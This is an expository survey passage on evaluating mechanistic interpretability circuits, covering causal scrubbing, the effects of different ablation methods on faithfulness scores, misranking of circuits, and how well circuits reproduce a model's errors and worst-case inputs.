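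A, B and C normally all read the same input. The algorithm gives them different inputs by treating the model as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. There are so many paths that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls causal scrubbing impractical for hypotheses of even moderate complexity. ACDC, the search method from that paper, avoids this problem by applying the same idea to much simpler hypotheses about only which edges matter.

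Causal scrubbing is stricter than the ordinary faithfulness test, which intervenes only outside the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of such methods, points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. Path patching is a simpler, related method. Miller and colleagues explain that its hypotheses cover only whether a path matters for the task, not what the path carries.

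### Why the replacements come from real inputs

Redwood Research chose resampling because people who say that a component doesn't matter usually mean that its output carries no information about the current input that the model needs for the task. Resampling tests this by substituting an activation from a random other input, which keeps everything typical of the component's output and removes only its connection with the current input. People rarely mean that the model never reads the output at all. Filling the output with enormous numbers would test that stronger claim, and would ruin the model's performance in nearly every real case.

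The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example where zero or mean ablation would mislead. Suppose a model trained with dropout normally relies on two modules, M1 and M2, but uses a third, M3, whenever M2 is switched off. Zeroing M2 makes the model use M3 and barely hurts performance, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling leaves M2 switched on but with the wrong information, and the model performs much worse.

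Li and Janson would count part of that damage as spoofing, the damage caused by feeding a model false information. Their objection matters less here than when measuring a component's importance. If a hypothesis is exactly right, every swap it permits is harmless, so any damage counts against it. But spoofing can make the damage much larger, so we can't tell from a low score how wrong the hypothesis is.

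### The parenthesis checker

The researchers first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They had already worked out by hand how they thought it did this. In their explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of open and closing ones. A third head checks that the nesting depth never goes negative, which would mean that a parenthesis had no match.

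They then specified where these heads get their information. The two counting heads should depend only on the first parenthesis position, where an earlier head has written the proportion of open parentheses in the whole string. The depth head should depend on every position, but only on whether the depth, counted from the right, is negative there.

The researchers scored these hypotheses by loss recovered, on a scale where 100 percent is the intact model's loss (0.0003) and 0 percent is the loss after they shuffled the right answers. The explanation recovered 88 percent with the detail about the counting heads, 84 percent with the detail about the depth head instead, and 72 percent with both.

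Redwood Research expected some decline, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. Under the full hypothesis, the model can compute a single prediction from 51 different strings, 42 of which feed the depth head, one for each position. A sign of imbalance at any position is enough to make that head signal an unbalanced string, so a small mistake about what the head detects can cause an error at any of the 42 positions. Still, a correct hypothesis would have preserved the model's performance even with all 51 strings. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways, either missing some pathways or naming features close but not identical to the ones the model uses.

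### Revising the account of induction heads

Induction heads were a harder test because researchers thought they already understood how these heads work. In the standard account, an induction head works with a previous-token head, as in the IOI circuit. For example, when text containing "Dursley" reaches a second "Durs", the induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and predicts it again.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The test used passages of web text, each cut off at a token after which repetition is an especially good guide to the next word. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 gap, so 0 percent means the induction heads contribute nothing while the rest of the model works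 normally. They can't be compared directly with the parenthesis scores, where 0 percent meant the whole model's output was unrelated to the answer.

The standard account makes a separate claim about each of an induction head's inputs. The query (what the head looks for) and the value (what it copies) should come straight from the token, with no help from the first attention layer. The key (what the head matches against) should come only from the previous-token head. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all of them together, and revised the account four times:

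| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Also allow the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Instead, simplify what three of those heads do | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

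The second revision reflects the idea that a match on several tokens is better evidence of a repeat than a match on one. The third deals with heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention on a given text differs greatly from their average attention, so replacing it with attention from another text made the model's predictions much worse.

The researchers preferred the fourth and final revision of the hypothesis to the third, even though it scored lower. The third exempted the troublesome heads from the test. The fourth claimed that three of them have the same effect as if they attended only to the current token, and this claim held up fairly well. A score therefore means little unless we also know how much the hypothesis claims. The hypothesis that claims the least, that every detail of the model matters, permits no swaps and so always scores 100 percent.

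Even the 86 percent hypothesis is less specific than the parenthesis explanation. It identifies which pathways carry important information but explains little about what that information means. The experiment does show convincingly that the simple account was wrong for this model, since the induction heads drew on several sources that the account left out. When the researchers described the first experiment to some of the people who had proposed that account, those people guessed the score roughly correctly, so they may have regarded the account as a simplification all along.

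### The IOI circuit under causal scrubbing

Variengien, one of the researchers who found the IOI circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing and reported the results in an online comment. The swapped-in activations came from sentences with the same template but different names. In the first experiment, all the MLPs stayed available along the circuit's paths, as in the original faithfulness test. The circuit kept 50 percent of the model's logit difference, compared with the published 87 percent. The second experiment specified more precisely how the circuit's heads connect, and the circuit kept only 22 percent.

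The averages are much too far from 87 for variation between sentences to explain the gap. The standard deviations were large, at 57 and 64 percentage points, but each average covered 100 sentences, so its standard error was only about 6 points (57 / √100 = 5.7).

Variengien suggested two reasons for the difference. The first is that resampling does more damage than mean ablation on this task, which fits what Li and Janson found later. The second is that causal scrubbing restricts information to the paths in the explanation. In the original test, a name mover could read the induction heads' correct output directly. Scrubbing blocks that route, because in the explanation this information reaches the name mover through the S-inhibition heads. The second reason is a problem for the explanation because it suggests that the 87 percent depended partly on routes it leaves out.

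Variengien thought that the circuit is probably among the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and nobody has a short description of them. Because of the result, Variengien thought less of the explanation but did not seriously doubt the paper's main claims.

### How a false explanation can pass

A low score counts against an explanation, but a high one doesn't prove it. One reason is that the test uses only inputs in the dataset. Suppose the first number in the earlier example is never 4. Then "greater than 3" and "greater than 4" agree on every input and permit the same swaps, so causal scrubbing can't tell which one A computes. Features that agree on most inputs are also hard to separate. For example, the researchers began with a deliberately simplified version of the parenthesis explanation, in which the counting heads check only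 for equal numbers of each kind. This version recovered 88 percent of the loss, and the score alone doesn't show that anything is missing. Adding the condition that the string starts with an open parenthesis, which their earlier work had pointed to, raised the score to 93 percent.

A very specific hypothesis may also leave the test with nothing to swap. Redwood Research gives the example of a feature that depends on a particular first name appearing at three exact positions in a text and a particular surname at three others. Probably only one text on the web fits, so the claim goes untested. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem, because the basic method swaps activations between texts only when the feature's values are exactly equal.

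An explanation can also score too well because it leaves out harmful parts, such as the negative name movers. Scrambling their output helps the model on sentences where the name movers were right anyway. As with the faithfulness score, this gain can hide the loss of helpful parts.

Scrambling can also reduce a model's errors by separating sources of noise that normally move together. Suppose two such sources each have a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 4. If the test draws them from different inputs, they partly cancel and the variance of the sum falls to 2. The scrubbed model then makes smaller errors than the real one, which makes the explanation look better than it is.

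The most extreme example in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* is an imaginary guessing game. A model sees a number and has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled code that the model cannot compute. In half of the rounds, the easy ones, a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one −1. In the other half, the hard ones, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one −20. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0. The model's best strategy is to guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5 points, and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which gives an overall average of 0.25.

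Suppose we test the false hypothesis that the model guesses in easy rounds but computes the correct answer in hard ones. Causal scrubbing replaces each round with a random one for which the hypothesis gives the same answer. For a hard round whose answer is 1, half of the replacements are other hard rounds, where the model says "I don't know", and half are easy rounds where the model guesses 1. This guess is correct for the original round, so it earns 10 points. The average score rises from 0 to 5 in hard rounds and falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in easy rounds, where half of the guesses turn into "I don't know". Overall, the scrubbed model averages 2.625 points, more than ten times the real model's average. The score rises because scrubbing chooses replacements for hard rounds using the correct answers, which the model can't compute.

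Two explanations with the same input-output behaviour may score equally well under causal scrubbing. If a hypothesis represents sorting a list as a single node, it passes whichever sorting algorithm the model uses. Breaking the algorithm into several nodes would let the test distinguish between them, but the method doesn't require that much detail. Researchers can even redraw the whole model as a lookup table, a list of every input with its output, which is accurate but explains nothing. The appendix treats this as acceptable because the method is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, leaving researchers to judge whether it is useful.

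### An adversary as the remedy

Each false explanation that scored too well ignored some relationship that would have lowered its score. The appendix therefore proposes letting an adversary add detail to the explanation. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original explanation left out something important. The test would combine two explanations by making only the swaps that both permit.

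In the guessing game, the adversary could add that easy and hard rounds differ. Scrubbing would then swap hard rounds only with other hard rounds, where the model always says "I don't know". The average would drop from 2.625 to the model's true 0.25, revealing that the hypothesis is false.

The adversary may need to redraw the model's graph in a way that doesn't fit the original drawing, and then there is no known way to combine the two hypotheses. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose ideas about explanation influenced the method, had worked on essentially this problem without solving it. The researchers also had no good way to reward specific explanations, and they expected explanations that survived an adversary to be too complicated for people to understand. They doubted that any efficient test could reject every false explanation, and they saw any explanation of a neural network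 as an argument that a later one might overturn.

### Reception and later use

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote a few months after publication that his biggest regret was thinking he could interpret the scores. If the scores had been around 95 percent, he would have been inclined to accept the explanations as basically correct. With the actual scores, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were nearly good enough for safety work or so incomplete as to be useless.

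In his later review, posted under Redwood Research's original article, he still considered the method by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. But he thought its main contribution was negative results, which had helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research within months. In his view, nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and nobody was likely to. He suggested that other researchers had little reason to adopt a test that is tedious to implement and makes their explanations look bad. He recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks.

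Another researcher replied that people had used causal scrubbing on many toy models with decent success. This researcher had written a separate implementation and found that earlier explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) held up quite well. People had also used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. These results are good evidence that accurate explanations can pass the test, so the low scores elsewhere aren't just due to an impossible standard. They don't contradict Shlegeris's claim about larger models, and the researcher agreed that the method had spread slowly partly because it kept showing that explanations were unfaithful.

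Redwood's experiments are too limited to establish Shlegeris's claim that faithful explanations are infeasible. They tested a handful of explanations, which the researchers had spent limited time improving, and only one of these, the IOI circuit, came from a model trained for general use. However, later work has done little to prove him wrong.

One success came from a much narrower claim. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese, and hypothesised that 11 channels in one layer track where the cheese is. Replacing their activations with those from another maze barely changed the network's behaviour when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and changed it more when the cheese was somewhere else. This supports the claim that those channels represent the cheese's location, but doesn't explain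 how the network finds the cheese or plans a route.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) is less encouraging. Its language models were trained with most of their weights forced to zero so that their circuits would be small and readable. Even so, the circuits weren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, one of causal scrubbing's two conditions alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation, so the paper used mean ablation for its main results. It argues that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, and also checks that removing the circuit destroys performance. It names full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.

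Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing, along with interchange interventions, as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit.

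## Why does the same circuit get different scores?

The IOI circuit scored much lower under causal scrubbing than in its original test, as expected, since causal scrubbing tests more claims. But a circuit's score can change just as much between two versions of the ordinary faithfulness test.

Miller and colleagues gave the first systematic account of why the same circuit gets different scores. To test a circuit, a researcher must choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what replacement values to use, and which token positions to ablate. The researcher must also choose whether to start from a clean or a corrupted run, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

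### Retesting the IOI circuit

They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test:

| Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate heads outside the circuit | Ablate connections outside the circuit | Much higher |
| Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Lower |
| Follow the token positions that the circuit specifies | Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Take the mean over about seven sentences per template | Use more sentences | Higher |
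| Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Even the order of the names affected the score. When John gives the drink, the circuit scored higher on sentences that begin with "John and Mary" than on those that begin with "Mary and John".

Some versions of the test give scores above 100 percent or below 0. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit ablates connections and follows the specified token positions, and its median score was well over 100 percent. If Wang and colleagues had used a different test, they might have trusted their circuit less and chosen different connections.

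The order of averaging and dividing can change the score a lot, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1.5. Averaging first gives (2 + 1.5) / (4 + 1) = 70 percent. Dividing first gives 50 percent and 150 percent, which average to 100 percent. Dividing first also gives much more weight to prompts where the model barely prefers one name over the other. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000 percent. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands.

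The score also depends on what researchers measure. Geng and colleagues retested the IOI circuit under resample ablation and found that it chose the same name as the full model 99 percent of the time. A circuit can lose much of the logit difference without changing its answer, because the answer changes only when the difference changes sign.

### Other circuits and newer models

As with the IOI circuit, scores varied when Miller and colleagues retested a circuit that helps a small model document Python code by naming a function's next argument. When they ablated connections, the circuit scored much higher with mean ablation than with resample ablation. It scored low when they tested it only at its specified token positions, which suggests that some of the computation happens at positions the description leaves out.

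The third example was a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When the whole model is mean-ablated, it is right about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. Under resample ablation, the replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the model gives that sport and is never right. The circuit also scored 0 under resample ablation. That doesn't contradict the researchers who found the circuit, because they only wanted to know where in the model the recall happens.

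Ablating connections raised the score for IOI, but it doesn't always do so. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 75 circuits that ACDC had found in five Pythia models for copying a repeated sequence. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, rather than only those ACDC had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. So a circuit may look accurate when researchers keep all of its components' outgoing connections, but fail when they keep only the selected ones.

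Activation patching can be a more lenient test than mean ablation. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, probably because it doesn't change whatever the two prompts share. But the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

The problem persists in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) built its circuits using patches from corrupted prompts, then tested some of them under mean ablation. On the Python task, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well under other ablations generally kept most of the model, so the smallest circuits, which are the easiest to understand, may be the most sensitive to the choice of ablation.

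### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that some of these disagreements have no right answer, because different ablations test the circuit on different tasks. Their clearest example is a transformer whose mechanism is known exactly because a tool called Tracr translated a short program into its weights (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, *Tracr*, 2023).

At each position, the program outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP marks each position with 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The head also has a direct connection to the input, but it uses only the tokens' positions from it.

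Whether that connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. The connection carries information about position, and position 3 is encoded the same way in every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Zeroing the activation removes the information about position, so the model fails and the connection looks necessary.

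Using different ablations distorted an earlier comparison of search methods. Conmy and colleagues treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit, but their search methods used resample ablation or approximated it, so the methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and made every method work with connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

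They draw the same lesson for IOI, that the "ablation partly determines the task." Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name.

This is convincing for the choice between zero and mean ablation, but it doesn't justify all the variation. The number of sentences averaged and the order of averaging and dividing are not part of the task. Other choices have a right answer. As Miller and colleagues say, a circuit made of connections should be tested by ablating connections. A simple precaution is to repeat an experiment with another type of ablation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did by rerunning its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

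### Models with known mechanisms

Compiled models let researchers check a test against the true circuit, which they can't do with GPT-2 small. But models compiled with Tracr aren't much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable in the program has its own directions in the residual stream, whereas trained models are thought to pack many features into overlapping directions.

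In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to build models with both known mechanisms and realistic weights. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 to carry out algorithms from Tracr programs and one to carry out a simplified version of the IOI circuit. For each model, they decided in advance which component should compute which variable. During training, they made matching swaps in the model and the algorithm (interchange interventions) and penalised the model if the two then gave different answers.

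This alone wasn't enough, because components with no assigned role still affected the output. So Gupta and colleagues also swapped those components' activations and penalised any change in the answer. They trained the main models until those models passed both checks on every validation example.

The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained models. ACDC also behaves more like it does on ordinary models when it is run on these models than when it is run on compiled ones. But these models are tiny and each runs a single algorithm, while a language model does a huge number of things with the same components.

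Even here, the true circuit depends partly on which type of ablation is used. Only the intended components affect the output under mean ablation, but some others also affect it under zero ablation. This happens because the training allows components outside the intended circuit to add a constant to the output, which only zero ablation removes.

Lindner and colleagues regard passing tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that fails on their small models won't give faithful results on the largest ones, which seems too strong. Plain EAP did poorly on their benchmark but well on several of the ordinary trained models in MIB. It possibly did poorly because it relies on gradients, which were very small after the models had been trained to a perfect score. A method may therefore fail on an artificial model because of how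 researchers made the model, and passing there doesn't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers could still use scores to choose between circuits if the scores of all circuits rose and fell together. Geng and colleagues tested whether this choice is reliable. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, so neither could score higher just by including more of the model, and gave each circuit two scores.

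The first, F, is a standard faithfulness score, the negative of the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's on 100 validation prompts. The second, Q, is their yardstick for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. On 100 other prompts, they ran the circuit three times, each time with replacement activations from a different prompt, and counted how often it gave the full model's answer. They call a pair misranked if

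Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that F prefers circuit W even though B reproduces more of the model's answers.

They took published circuits and replaced some of their parts, from a single part up to three quarters of the circuit, with parts from outside. One of these circuits completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" in GPT-2 small, where the year has to be later than 1732. On this Greater-Than task, Q counts valid years instead of matching answers. F misranked 4.4 percent of pairs of edited circuits with resample ablation, 6.2 percent with mean ablation and 53.4 percent with zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

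Zero ablation sometimes ranks circuits more accurately than mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9 percent of pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9 percent.

Misranking also affected circuits found by search methods. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for four tasks in ordinary trained models. Edge-SP, like Edge Pruning, learns which connections to keep.

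| Search method | F with resample ablation | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Switching to another metric didn't help much. Under resample ablation, scores based on KL divergence misranked 18.0 percent of pairs, compared with 17.6 percent for probability difference and 16.4 percent for logit difference on the same pairs.

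Most of the misranked pairs under resample ablation lost little in Q. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, which is two answers out of 300 with one answer per run, so many of these pairs might well swap places on a fresh set of prompts. Only 36 of the 959 pairs lost 5 points or more. For edited circuits under zero ablation, about two thirds of the misranked pairs lost at least 5 points, which chance can't explain.

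A more basic objection is that Q itself uses resample ablation. When F uses zero ablation and disagrees with Q, this shows that the two kinds of ablation favour different circuits, as Miller and colleagues would expect, but not that zero ablation is wrong. When F also uses resample ablation, the two tests can disagree only because they use different prompts and because one compares probabilities and the other compares answers.

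Geng and colleagues accept that a high Q doesn't show that a circuit is the real mechanism. In Q's favour, the known circuits in ten InterpBench models scored between 97 and 100 percent, and replacing more of a circuit generally lowered its Q. Replacing three quarters of the IOI circuit, for example, lowered its Q from 99 percent to an average of 48 percent. But the published circuit for the Python task scored only 34 percent, and several search methods found circuits of the same size that scored higher, so either the published circuit is poor or Q is a poor measure on that task.

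### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues think that misranking happens partly because the test changes how the circuit itself behaves. The heads in a circuit still compute normally during the test, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. Geng and colleagues call this change in the circuit's surroundings context distortion. If the strange inputs disrupt one circuit less than another, that circuit can get a higher score without being closer to what the model normally does. Using real activations from another prompt doesn't avoid the problem, because a value that is normal for one prompt may be disruptive in another.

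To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs from the search results that were misranked on both the validation and held-out prompts and had a gap in Q of at least half a percentage point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the connections outside them to their values from the full model's run on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of connections, looking for one that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had used resample ablation. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the available groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough.

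So the replaced values affect which circuit wins, and sometimes a few of them are enough to change the result. It is less clear that distortion is the main cause of misranking. With up to 50 attempts per pair, a search might also overturn many correct rankings, and Geng and colleagues didn't test how often restoring randomly chosen values changes the winner. Restored values may also give a circuit information that it couldn't have computed itself, so the procedure can't serve as a better score. Geng and colleagues know of no way to isolate a circuit without distorting its surroundings.

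### Deciding whether two models share a circuit

Similar choices affect claims that two models use the same circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model trained with 75 percent of its weights held at zero.

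They listed the ten most-used attention heads in each circuit and measured the overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.666, roughly the score for two lists that share eight of their ten heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the procedure broke ties by numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the models and the extracted circuits unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head.

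When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 they got from random draws weighted by the groups' scores. Repeated extractions from one model overlapped by about 0.8, but the random baseline there was at least 0.75. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and what overlap they would expect by chance.

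Some of their findings were more stable. They compared three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, and the circuits' ranking by size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads. They also removed the components that a model used for proofs combining several rules but not for the corresponding single-rule proofs. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99 percent.

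## What can a high average score hide?

Suppose a model favours the right name by 3 logits on each of four IOI prompts, while a circuit favours it by 8, 6, −1 and −1. The circuit's average is also 3, so its faithfulness score is perfect (if the empty circuit favours neither name). But the circuit at least doubles the model's margin on two prompts and favours the wrong name on the other two.

The real IOI circuit has a milder form of this problem. Miller and colleagues found that it matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They argue that a good explanation should score about equally well across prompts, because otherwise very high scores may offset very low ones in the average. They ask researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

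The most extreme scores are less alarming than they look, because they usually come from dividing by a model response close to 0, as in the earlier 10,000 percent example. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) explain this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, and searched for a separate circuit on each prompt so that no circuit had to suit several prompts. One circuit's score was still about 20 away from the ideal value of 1. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts with weak responses than on the others.

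But they also found that when the response is weak, the most important connections contribute much less than usual, while the many minor ones contribute about the same amount. A circuit of a fixed size then captures a smaller share of what drives the output, so its weakness is real, although the division exaggerates it.

### Right answers and errors

GPT-2 small rarely gets IOI wrong. Zhang and colleagues found 884 errors in 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1 percent of the time without explaining a single error. They therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. These are the results under mean ablation:

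| Circuit | Faithfulness score | Agreement on all correct answers | Agreement on correct answers as close as the errors | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

The test allows only two answers, so tossing a coin would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer because they tend to give the right name even when the model doesn't. The hand-made circuit gives the right answer on about 85 percent of the prompts that the model gets wrong.

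The goal of the three automatic searches was to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes. But the model got only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts wrong, so a search could score well without matching the model on those prompts.

The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, though. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38 percent of the search prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1 percent of the model's edges reproduced 80.3 percent of its correct answers and only 54.4 percent of its errors.

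A better explanation is that the model makes many of its errors by narrow margins. If the wrong name scores only slightly higher than the right one, a small inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. On the hard science questions, narrow margins accounted for the whole gap between correct answers and errors in one Llama circuit. The circuit reproduced 80.0 percent of all correct answers and 54.9 percent of the errors, but only 46.7 percent of the correct answers paired with those errors.

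On IOI, close calls explain much less of the gap between correct answers and errors. The circuits still reproduced 82 to 95 percent of the close correct answers (fourth column of the table). The gap shrank from 84 to 80 points for the hand-made circuit and from 57 to 40 for EAP-IG.

On the Python task, where the small model is wrong about a third of the time, the EAP-IG circuit did reproduce most of the errors (69.4 percent), along with 65.6 percent of the correct answers. The results also depend on the choice of ablation. Under resample ablation, the four IOI circuits reproduced between 18 and 51 percent of the errors, but they also lost more of the correct answers.

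### Getting the errors back

Zhang and colleagues gave the model's errors more weight during the search. When errors made up half of the total weight, ACDC's circuits for IOI reproduced 37.0 percent of them instead of 9.3 percent, but agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. On 100,000 prompts with the usual error rate, the circuits would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

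Restoring parts that the hand-made circuit had left out worked much better. A search through all 144 heads at various token positions selected 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on the model's errors and fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent on its correct answers. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

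The circuit's larger size alone does not explain the improvement, because random additions with the same structure reproduced only 17 to 41 percent of the errors. Nor was the improvement a general shift towards the wrong name. Adding a constant bias in that direction, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20 percent. On another fresh sample, the enlarged circuit's loss of correct answers was somewhat larger, at 0.85 points. The bigger drawback is that the circuit grew from 26 heads at specified positions to 89, and nobody has described what most of the additions do.

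The researchers traced how some of the restored heads cause errors. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, and the text ends "Courtney gave a bone to". The model wrongly answers "Courtney". The restored heads carry information about the object, here the bone, which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name. Inserting only this changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors.

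They also replaced the model's information about the object with the information it computes when the object is a snack. This corrected the answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads.

The object John gives to Mary plays no role in the three-step account, but it does affect the answer on these prompts. The average score did not show this because the prompts are so rare.

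### The worst inputs

Splitting the prompts into successes and errors still gives an average for each group. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the individual inputs where a circuit does worst. They tested three circuits under resample ablation, each on a million pairs of a prompt and a replacement input. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, which is 0 when the two agree exactly.

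In one version of the test, the two inputs matched in everything the task doesn't depend on, such as the place and object in IOI. In the other, the researchers paired inputs without this restriction.

| Circuit | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: worst | Free pairs: average | Free pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python task | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
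| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the model is certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of 55 percent, and a divergence of 8.83 means a probability of 0.015 percent.

The inputs that cause such failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the text ends "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", more than 6 logits ahead of its next most likely prediction.

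The failures often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers speculate that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. In the matched test, seven of the ten worst prompts they list involve one of these objects, although the dataset has eight objects in total. The free test is weaker evidence, because its ten worst pairs contain only six different prompts, three of which involve a basketball. Still, the results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding about the bone. The object seems to matter in ways that the explanation leaves out, whether or not romance is the reason.

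One objection to free pairing is that it is unfair, because the replacement activations carry false information into the run. On the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement input, which had an argument named "file", and the circuit answered "file" every time even though the word wasn't in the prompt. This may be the damage that Li and Janson call spoofing. The researchers defend free pairing by arguing that the IOI explanation gives the place and object no role, so changing them should be harmless. That is a fair test of the explanation, but the matched results are more convincing because they don't depend on this argument, and their worst cases are still very bad.

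The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst free pairs, its top answer matched the model's. Those pairs were the worst because the prompts had late years such as 1694, which leave few valid endings, while the replacements came from years ending in 01, which allow almost any. So a circuit can hold up under this kind of test, at least on a narrow task.

### Is a task one behaviour or several?

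All of these tests use only prompts that the researchers chose. A harder question is whether an explanation still holds when the wording changes but the task stays the same.

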